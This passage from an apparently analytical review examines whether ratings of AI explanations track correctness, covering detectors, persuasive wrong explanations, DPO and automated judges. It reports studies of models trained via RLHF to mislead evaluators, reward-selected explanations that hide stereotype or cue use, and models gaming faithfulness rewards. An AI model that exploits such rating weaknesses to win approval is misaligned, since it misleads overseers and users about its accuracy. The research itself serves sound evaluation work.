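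The explanation for the right label scored clearly higher for hateful tweets, but the explanation for the wrong label scored higher for non-hateful ones. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, its wrong explanations of non-hateful tweets were still rated more persuasive, but only slightly (3.27 against 3.21).

On average across the table, explanations scored just under half a point higher on persuasiveness when they argued for the correct label, as given by the dataset, and about 0.8 points higher when they argued that the tweet was hateful.

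Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tweets. Many in HateXplain are crude, and some that annotators labelled normal contain slurs, so GPT-3 struggled to argue reasonably that they were harmless. The participants' own opinions may also have contributed. Without any explanation, they gave the tweets labelled normal an average hatefulness of 3.16, slightly above the middle of the scale, so the explanation for the wrong label agreed with what many of them already thought.

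It is also debatable how wrong that label was. The researchers deliberately drew half of the tweets from those on which HateXplain's three annotators had split two to one, so for 25 of the 50 tweets labelled normal, one of the three had chosen "hateful". High ratings for explanations that agree with that annotator are weak evidence that people overlook errors. The clear result for hateful tweets is not strong evidence that people notice errors either, because participants already considered those tweets hateful and may have marked down any argument that they were not.

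Questions with objective answers avoid this difficulty. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response presented as an AI system's, and these responses were right half the time. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations, asking it to justify the right answer for correct responses and the wrong answer for incorrect ones. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the response offered good justification for its answer.

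On these questions, raters gave explanations of correct answers an average of 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings did not indicate which explanations supported a true answer. When the response also included three links to sources, the averages were 5.99 for correct answers and 5.44 for wrong ones. For hate speech, Aziz found that raters trusted explanations almost as much when the verdict was wrong as when it was right.

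Kim and colleagues deliberately chose only questions that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered correctly, so most people could not recognise a wrong answer from memory. The result applies best to people reading a misinformation detector's explanation of an unfamiliar claim.

Another example comes from recommender systems, which suggest products or films. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people gave their highest ratings to explanations that could not have been correct about the user's preferences or about how the system worked. Ratings for the top conditions differed only slightly, so this is better evidence that the errors did little to lower ratings than that they raised them.

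### Wrong conclusions from true statements

A language model can also make a wrong answer more convincing with an explanation that raters still consider factually correct. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked the second-best answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and told three language models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. Crowd workers gave 1, 3 or 5 points for how convincing the answer was before and after they read the explanation, and for the explanation's fluency and factual correctness.

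| Explanation by | Answer convincing, before | Answer convincing, after | Fluency | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.85 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 4.55 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.46 | 4.04 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large. The ratings given before raters saw an explanation already vary a good deal between the models, so the groups of raters probably differed. This makes it risky to conclude that GPT-4 was the most persuasive.

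Raters may have been right to give explanations of wrong answers a factual-correctness score as high as 4.68, because an explanation can support a wrong answer with true statements. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5-Turbo argued for "trouble", which the dataset counts as wrong. Its explanation correctly states that governments sometimes face too many conflicts and challenges, and that these can get in the way of good decisions. The answer is wrong because another option fits better, and the explanation does not compare the two fairly.

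Much of the persuasion seems to have come from selective, one-sided argument. Ajwani and colleagues used another version of GPT-4 to look for ten persuasive strategies in the explanations. In GPT-4's explanations of the everyday questions, it detected one-sided comparison with the other options in 90 per cent, selective evidence in 79 per cent, selective facts in 67 per cent and logical fallacies in only 11 per cent. Nobody checked whether the statements were true, so the number of false ones is unknown. The study also did not collect ratings for explanations of the correct answers, so it does not show whether raters could tell them from explanations of wrong answers.

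A detector that calls a fake photograph real can mislead its readers in the same way. If it lists five natural-looking features and omits the garbled sign, a rater who checks all five statements will find nothing wrong with them.

### What wrong explanations do to people's judgements

Raters can give an explanation a low score and still be influenced by it. In Wang and colleagues' study, the explanations that defended hateful tweets as not hateful were rated the least persuasive of the four groups in the table, at 2.33. Yet people who read them judged the tweets 0.39 points less hateful than people who read no explanation. Step-by-step explanations for the same wrong label were rated more persuasive, at 2.79, but lowered judgements by only 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant.

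Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations caused people to misjudge roughly 20 per cent of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged when the majority view of its three raters differed from the majority view in the round without explanations. A misjudgement is therefore a change of opinion, and the new opinion could be closer to the dataset's label than the old one.

Some opinions would also have changed without explanations, because different people took part in each round. One tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about what its writer posts, and three people who saw no explanation rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4. Three new people could easily have produced a different majority. The researchers did not run a second round without explanations, which would have shown how much of the 20 per cent was due to chance.

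Fact-checking provides firmer evidence because the claims are definitely true or false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used claims written to be hard to verify. Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of claims that people judged correctly, separating those where ChatGPT's verdict was right (78 per cent of claims) from those where it was wrong.

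| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87 | 43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73 | 56 |

Over all claims, people judged 74 per cent correctly with explanations and 73 per cent with paragraphs, and they needed one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who read the paragraphs and 49 per cent for those who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, so they did not seem to be more suspicious of the wrong ones.

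These people made decisions and did not rate the explanations. They also saw ChatGPT's verdict, so the 35 per cent could reflect deference to the verdict more than belief in the reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing false verdicts with and without explanations. Its 589 participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), read feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw GPT-3's explanation of it.

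A false verdict alone increased belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and reduced belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation strengthened these effects by a smaller amount, 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively. This suggests that people did not notice that the reasons were bad, because noticing should have weakened the effect of the false verdict.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The honest and deceptive explanations were similar in length, reading level and tone, so those features are unlikely to be the cause. But they did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may have a simpler explanation than deception being especially persuasive. Someone who already leans towards the right answer has little room to move further towards it and plenty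 of room to move away. The result shows that wrong explanations can be very influential, but not that people prefer them to correct ones.

### Ratings that fell with accuracy

Other results are more favourable to raters. The 18 annotators who assessed the hate speech system in *Explain the Flag* gave its explanations of wrong verdicts lower scores for content, though fluency scores remained acceptable, so fluent writing apparently did not make up for a bad argument. Liartis and colleagues consider the lower content scores natural, since the system was justifying a mistake.

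The evidence for this finding is limited because the paper does not publish separate scores for right and wrong verdicts. It does publish scores by language, and it attributes the low content scores for Greek partly to more false alarms. The results for the version of the system built on Claude fit that explanation. In English, 92 per cent of its flags were correct and content averaged 4.24 out of 5, while in Greek 75 per cent were correct and content averaged 3.35. But for the version built on smaller Llama models, 82 per cent of flags were correct in both languages, and the content score still fell from 3.92 in English to 3.19 in Greek. The Greek explanations must have been worse for other reasons, or the Greek raters were stricter.

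The annotators had also labelled the same texts themselves, so someone who had judged a post harmless could reasonably mark down an explanation of why it was hateful without checking its statements. Their complaints suggest that this happened. They could tick "incorrect details", but this was never among the two most frequent complaints for any language or model. They objected more often to irrelevant information and wordiness, and Liartis and colleagues observed that explanations of wrong verdicts tended to contain extra material to justify the decision. Even if raters recognised only this padding, their scores were still useful, because padding tended to accompany wrong verdicts.

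Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that ratings and results agreed on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with the help of an AI's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other groups also saw either a language model's explanation, an expert's explanation or the AI's probability for each option. An AI error counted as corrected if the student chose the right answer instead.

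| Shown with the AI's answer | Understanding (1–5) | Clarity (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Students' accuracy (%) | AI errors corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 | 72.5 | 47.5 |
| Expert's explanation | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 55.5 | 36.2 |
| Probabilities | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| Nothing else | – | – | – | 48.5 | 27.5 |

The language model's explanations had the highest ratings on every question, and the students who saw them were the most accurate by a wide margin. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. They also corrected more of the AI's errors, so their higher accuracy did not come only from following it more often. A developer who chose the format with the best ratings would have chosen the one that led to the highest accuracy.

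They still missed more than half of those errors. The evidence that explanations helped them catch errors is also less reliable than the evidence on accuracy, because the paper gives the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying mistake. The ratings are averages over all ten questions, so they show that students liked the most helpful format, but not whether students gave lower ratings to the four explanations that defended a wrong answer.

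In two studies from the same paper, people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. In one, 27 people answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Seeing the explanation barely changed their accuracy, which was then 48.8 per cent, but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In the other study, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

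Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal tasks better than visual ones, because a reader has to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. If so, written explanations would suit fake-image detection poorly. But the studies used different language models, and the one in the LSAT study was newer, so the quality of the explanations may have mattered more than the type of task.

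### When raters notice errors

An error is easiest to catch when the explanation itself reveals it. Three of the twelve wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants gave these three explanations an average of 5.13 for justification, compared with 5.59 for the consistent ones. They still accepted the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent. With only three self-contradictory explanations, these differences could partly reflect the particular questions.

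Si and colleagues found the same pattern in the reasons people gave for their decisions. Among those who saw only an explanation and correctly overruled it, the most common reason, at 41 per cent, was that the explanation contradicted itself. Danry and colleagues also found that an explanation's logic mattered. They called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. "The mayor did not speak in Paris, because the mayor has never been there" would be valid, while "because Paris is a busy city" would not. When the AI wrongly supported a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant.

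Checking for consistency does not help raters catch an explanation that is coherent but false. The shadow explanation in the street example is consistent, so only someone who looks at the shadows will find the mistake. Raters therefore need access to evidence, and they have to use it. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Participants rated the justification for wrong answers 4.08 on average when they had opened a source and 4.87 when they had not. For correct answers, the averages were much closer, at 5.04 and 5.29. Participants thus distinguished more sharply between right and wrong answers when they had opened a source, although those who already had doubts may have been more likely to open one.

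Sources that readers don't open can have the opposite effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of language models' answers treated the number of references as a sign of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. Showing an explanation next to the evidence may also make people rely less on the evidence. When ChatGPT had misjudged a claim, Si and colleagues' participants judged it correctly about 54 per cent of the time with only the Wikipedia paragraphs, but 43 per cent of the time when they also had ChatGPT's explanation. The groups were small, so the size of this drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a fact-checker should read the documents before the detector's explanation.

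Expertise probably helps, but the studies do not isolate its effect. Liartis and colleagues' annotators had experience with hate speech, and their ratings changed when verdicts were wrong, but they had also labelled the texts, which could explain the result. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it more after a deceptive explanation. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, since overconfident people rate themselves highly. A developer should therefore select expert raters by their record on similar inputs, not by how much they say they know.

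Researchers have also tried to expose errors by showing people an argument for each side. In Wang and colleagues' study, average judgements were almost the same with both explanations as with none. Pairs of step-by-step explanations led to the fewest misjudgements, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who saw them never scrolled through the whole text. Misjudgements fell further when the researchers excluded those people.

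Two arguments also protected Si and colleagues' participants from ChatGPT's mistakes, raising their accuracy on those claims from 35 to 56 per cent. But accuracy fell from 87 to 73 per cent on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, because people no longer had a verdict to follow. If p is the share of correct verdicts, both formats lead to the same overall accuracy when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

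which gives p = 0.60. On these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the detector is right less than 60 per cent of the time. It may still be worthwhile where wrong verdicts do much more harm than missed correct ones, as when a platform bans somebody.

Reading two opposing arguments does not settle a question of fact. For one claim about a baseball manager, ChatGPT's argument for the claim ranked him third in career wins, and its argument against it ranked him fifth. Readers could see the disagreement but not which ranking was correct. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people one explanation based on a claim's wording and another based on its social context, such as who had shared it. When the two conflicted, people detected misinformation no better than with no explanation. Some examined the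 claim more critically, while others relied on what they already believed.

Asking about content and fluency separately lets raters record that an explanation is well written but wrong. This worked for Liartis and colleagues, but raters sometimes give wrong explanations lower fluency scores too. Wang and colleagues' participants rated GPT-3's fluency at 3.04 when it defended hateful tweets and 3.85 when it argued that the same tweets were hateful. The wrong explanations may have been less well written, or participants who rejected the argument may have marked down the grammar too.

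Specific questions about the input make this less likely. For the shadow explanation, a developer could ask raters whether the shadows in the photograph fall in different directions, and whether such a difference would be a sign of a fake. The developer could also ask whether the picture contains any clear flaw that the explanation does not mention. This would reveal the kind of omission that made wrong answers convincing in Ajwani and colleagues' study.

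## Explanations and automated judges trained on preferences

The experiments so far collected ratings of explanations that already existed. Developers also use preferences to shape a detector's explanations, either by generating several and showing the best-rated one or by training the model on the ratings. This can weaken any correlation between preference and accuracy, because selection and training favour whatever raises ratings most easily.

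### When words are cheaper than accuracy

Suppose raters give an explanation one point for each real flaw it names and one point for every 20 words. Before training, every explanation is 40 words long and names zero, one, two or three flaws, each equally often. The ratings run from 2 to 5 and correlate perfectly with the number of flaws.

The developer then trains the detector to earn higher ratings. The detector can add 20 words just by describing more of the scenery, but to name another flaw it would have to recognise something in the image that it currently misses. Suppose each explanation names as many flaws as before, but half of the explanations grow to 100 words and half to 200, regardless of how many flaws they name.

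| | Average number of flaws | Words | Average rating | Correlation of rating with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 40 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| After training | 1.5 | 100 or 200 | 9.0 | 0.41 |

The average rating has more than doubled, but accuracy has not improved. A 200-word explanation that names no flaws now scores 10, while a 100-word explanation that names three scores 8. The raters give as much credit for naming a flaw as before, but most of the variation in their ratings now comes from length.

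If training had made every explanation 200 words long, the correlation among the new explanations would still be 1. But a comparison with the untrained detector would be misleading, because the average rating would have risen from 3.5 to 11.5.

Training on preferences can also improve accuracy. If the detector already recognises flaws but leaves them out of its explanations, naming them is an easy change too. The result depends on both what raters value and what the model can easily change.

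### Direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to score highly with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of texts. For an input x, a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, it minimises

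−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred text, and lowers that of the rejected text, relative to the copy. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred text and halving that of the rejected text lowers the loss to 0.63.

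Nothing in the formula depends on why one text is preferred. Whether DPO favours accurate explanations therefore depends on where the label comes from.

### Where the "preferred" label comes from

Language models wrote most of the AIGI-Holmes training pairs that Zhou and colleagues call "human-aligned". The researchers prompted the models for one explanation that fitted the image's true label and another that contradicted it. They used the first as the preferred text and the second as the rejected text.

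People were involved in only about 2,000 further pairs, whose images make up roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the total. Three of the researchers and two annotators suggested corrections to the model's explanations, the language model DeepSeek-V3 made the changes, and the corrected version became the preferred text. Nobody voted, but the corrections pass on five people's ideas of a good explanation as well as fixing any real errors they caught.

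Raters preferred the version trained with DPO, which raised the Elo rating from 10.67 to 11.42. The seven ratings in the comparison average 10, so they are evidently ordinary Elo ratings divided by 100. On the ordinary scale the increase is 75 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.61 against the earlier version.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. BLEU-1, which measures the share of an explanation's words that also occur in the reference, rose from 0.445 to 0.622. METEOR, which also considers how much of the reference the explanation covers, fell from 0.317 to 0.311. Annotators had corrected the reference explanations and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten them, so some of the gain in BLEU-1 may come from imitating DeepSeek's wording.

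*Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the competition organised by Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues. In the system's preference training, the preferred text is a reference explanation from XPlainVerse, and the rejected text is a copy that a language model has damaged by removing important evidence, inserting details that are in the image but irrelevant to the verdict, or both. Xu and colleagues chose these errors because an untrained model omitted important evidence in 68.3 per cent of 1,000 sampled explanations and included irrelevant details in 57.7 per cent.

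Training on both kinds of damage makes length an unreliable guide to which text is better, an advantage the paper does not mention. Inserting details lengthens a text and removing evidence presumably shortens it, so a model trained only on insertions could learn to write less, and one trained only on removals could learn to write more. The table compares the training methods using F1 scores for facts and claims, which measure agreement with a reference, as EntityScore and EvidenceScore do.

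| Training | Facts | Claims | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 | 0.336 | 0.604 |
| Imitating references | 0.517 | 0.422 | 0.667 |
| + DPO, evidence removed | 0.567 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| + DPO, irrelevant details inserted | 0.574 | 0.504 | 0.686 |
| + DPO, all three kinds of damage | 0.597 | 0.523 | 0.718 |

These gains are substantial, and raters' preferences did not directly produce them. But the test references come from the same dataset as the preferred texts, so a model can also score higher by reproducing that dataset's patterns and mistakes. In the paper's example of an edited football photograph, the trained model's explanation follows the reference almost point by point.

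Xu and colleagues also want explanations to reflect the model's decision process, but this training cannot achieve that. A separate image classifier produces the verdict, and the explanation model receives only the image and the label. The training pairs contain no information about what the classifier relied on.

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, derive the label from the detector itself. Their detectors classify hotel and product reviews as truthful or deceptive. In one example, GPT-4 cites a review's positive language both as a reason to call it truthful and as a reason to call it deceptive. An explanation that supports both verdicts equally well cannot show why the detector chose one of them. To measure this, they calculate how much the explanation e raises the detector's odds for its own verdict a:

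consistency = log [ P(a | review, e) / P(not a | review, e) ] − log [ P(a | review) / P(not a | review) ]

Suppose a detector gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.80. If adding the explanation to the input raises the probability to 0.90, the odds rise from 4 to 9 and the score is 0.81. If the probability falls to 0.70, the score is −0.54 and the explanation counts as inconsistent. By this measure, 85.6 per cent of explanations from a Mistral model were inconsistent, compared with 75.4 per cent from Llama-2 and 61.7 per cent from Yi-1.5. Zhao and Daumé summarise these results as more than 62 per cent.

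Some of these explanations may be better than their scores suggest. If a detector's confidence is 99.9 per cent without the explanation and 99 per cent after it, the score is −2.3, although the confidence has hardly changed. Any extra text might have that effect on a very confident detector. Inserting unrelated text in the same place would show how much of the inconsistency comes from adding text at all.

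For DPO, the researchers sampled 80 explanations per review, using those with the highest consistency as the preferred texts and those with the lowest as the rejected texts. Average consistency rose for every model on both datasets but stayed below zero in three of the six cases. They then tested faithfulness with a form of simulation. Student language models learned from 10 or 20 reviews and the detector's verdicts on them, with or without its explanations, then predicted its verdicts on new reviews. The table gives the students' F1 scores.

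| Student learned from | Hotels: Mistral | Hotels: Llama-2 | Hotels: Yi-1.5 | Products: Mistral | Products: Llama-2 | Products: Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 55.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 67.8 |
| Verdicts and explanations before DPO | 66.2 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 75.5 |
| Verdicts and explanations after DPO | 69.8 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 85.2 |

DPO improved the predictions in all six cases, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. This is good evidence that the explanations became more informative, but weaker evidence that they became more faithful. The detectors had F1 scores of 93 to 94 on validation data, so a student that learned genuine signs of a fake review would predict their verdicts well even if the detectors used other signs. The study also did not measure whether people preferred the more consistent explanations.

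Other researchers take the label from direct tests of faithfulness. Sun samples several chains of reasoning, scores them with a faithfulness measure, and uses the highest-scoring chain as the preferred text and the lowest-scoring as the rejected text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the results of interventions on the text to train a model that explains a reward model's choices.

Models can also learn to exploit these measures during training. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when its decisions depended on its written reasoning, but the reasoning became no more faithful on any of the paper's tests. One explanation the paper gives is that a model can earn this reward by depending on whether reasoning text is present, whatever that text contains.

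### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train language models on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Human evaluators judged the answers in limited time. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions and 18.3 for programs.

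In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. For the reading questions, this was probably because training had not improved the explanations, and evaluators who found them unconvincing answered "unsure".

Later work has undermined the main result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. Chandna et al. fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. The 2024 figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The length example still shows that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is in practice.

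Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, ran a more controlled test with automated reward models in place of people. They had a Llama model choose a pronoun for sentences that mention an occupation and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. The model wrote 16 responses to each sentence, and the researchers kept the one a reward model scored highest. This selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent. To check whether the occupation caused these answers, they replaced it with a neutral word such as "person". With selection, the difference this replacement made grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the occupation rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

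The results on a second task were less clear-cut. The model solved maths problems with the solution in the prompt and an instruction not to use it. Selection raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent and lowered acknowledgements from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. But the benefit from the forbidden solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Much of the higher accuracy must therefore have come from picking better answers rather than from more cheating.

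Neither a reward model nor a person can judge from the response alone whether its explanation is faithful. Ferreira and colleagues therefore removed the forbidden cue, checked whether the answer changed, and gave the reward model the result along with the response. This reduced misleading explanations. A developer of an image detector could do the same by painting over the road sign, rerunning the detector and giving the judge the result.

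Without such information, automated judges can favour unfaithful text. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had GPT-4o compare responses that gave the same answer, only some of which acknowledged that a cue in the prompt had influenced it. GPT-4o preferred the unfaithful responses, which left this out, in 63 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model that wrote them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this tendency faithfulness bias.

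### A judge trained on degraded explanations

Kuckreja and colleagues trained DeepfakeJudge, an automated judge of fake-image explanations, on top-rated explanations and four deliberately worsened versions of each. An evaluator model scored the worsened versions, and a generator rewrote any whose scores did not match their intended ratings. The larger of two judges chose the version with the higher intended rating in 96.2 per cent of 2,000 test pairs.

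This figure measures agreement with quality levels that a language model constructed. The two human experts matched the intended order slightly less often on their own 100 pairs, so the judge may follow that order more closely than people do. The judge could have learned the generator's habits, such as hedging at the lower quality levels. The researchers paraphrased the training texts to discourage this. Without paraphrasing, the smaller judge's accuracy fell from 94.4 to 89.1 per cent, and its rank correlation with the intended ratings from 0.92 to 0.60.

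The paper is inconsistent about whether the judge is given the image's true label (real or fake). One figure describes the judge's output as "Without knowledge of Ground Truth", but the text, the training formula and both evaluation prompts include the label, so the judge does receive it. The figure may mean only that the judge has no reference explanation.

Knowing the label makes many pairs easier to judge, because the lowest-rated versions often give the wrong verdict. Suppose the test pairs come evenly from the five quality levels. If only the lowest level has wrong verdicts, checking the verdict against the label identifies the better version in four of the ten possible pairings. If the lowest two levels do, it identifies the better version in six. Guessing at random on the rest would bring the score to 70 or 80 per cent. DeepfakeJudge's 96.2 per cent is much higher than that, but 50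 per cent is the wrong baseline for it.

Kuckreja and colleagues report that the judge's scores for different detectors correlate strongly with the detectors' accuracy, and present this as support for the judge. But the judge is given the true label, so it could produce this correlation by marking down wrong verdicts without looking at the image. A moderator with a new image also has no true label to give the judge.

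The judge's 98.9 per cent agreement with people was measured on pairs that the two experts had compared. The researchers kept only the pairs on which both experts agreed, which should leave 90 of the 100. But most of the published scores correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 88, the number that both experts judged in the intended order. The test therefore probably left out every pair on which either expert departed from that order, in which case DeepfakeJudge got 87 of 88 right. Qwen-3-VL-235B, a general model without this training, scored 99.4 per cent on the same test, so these pairs were too easy to show any benefit from a specialised judge.

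The judge also scored human-written explanations of face-swapped images from another dataset, giving them an average of 3.18 out of 5. There were no human ratings to compare this with. In one published example, it gave a 5 with a rationale that repeats the prompt's definition of a 5 almost word for word and doesn't mention anything in the image.

### Judges that match annotators' choices

*Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* compares automated judges' choices with those of human annotators. The seven models that wrote the explanations also served as judges, this time without the true label. The table shows how often each judge matched the annotators.

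| Judge | Clear winner (%) | All four answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.76 | 68.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.26 | 68.92 |
| GPT-4o | 85.59 | 60.62 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 84.54 | 66.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.28 | 29.37 |
| o3 | 82.17 | 64.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 77.12 | 31.35 |

The clear-winner column probably leaves out comparisons in which the judge answered "tie" or "both bad". Annotators named a winner in 2,628 of about 3,000 comparisons. If the judge had matched 88.76 per cent of those, its agreement over all comparisons would be at least about 78 per cent, but it was 68.35 per cent.

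*RewardBench* emphasises the gap between the best judge's score of 88.76 per cent and the 98.3 per cent agreement between two annotators. There is no such gap when all four answers are allowed, as the best judge matched the annotators 68.92 per cent of the time and the annotators matched each other on 68 of 100 pairs.

Suppose a judge always chose a Gemini model's explanation over any other model's, and tossed a coin when both or neither came from Gemini. Based on the published wins and losses, it would match the annotators in about 77 per cent of the comparisons with a winner, the same as the weakest judge in the table. Gemini's explanations tended to be longer and more detailed, so a judge could come close to this rule by favouring length and detail, without checking any statements. The top two judges are also the models that wrote the most popular explanations, and any bias towards their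 own writing would have raised their scores.

High agreement shows that a judge can replace similar raters on similar explanations, which saves time and money, but it doesn't show that the raters were right. Suppose raters choose the more accurate explanation in 60 per cent of pairs and a judge agrees with them in 90 per cent. The judge then chooses the more accurate explanation in 50 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on whether its disagreements correct the raters' mistakes or add new ones.

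Agreement is also weak evidence of how the judge will perform as a training reward. Training favours explanations that the judge scores highly, including any it overrates, so the overrated ones may become far more common than they were in the original test. A developer would need to check a sample of the new explanations against the images and measure the judge's accuracy again on that sample.
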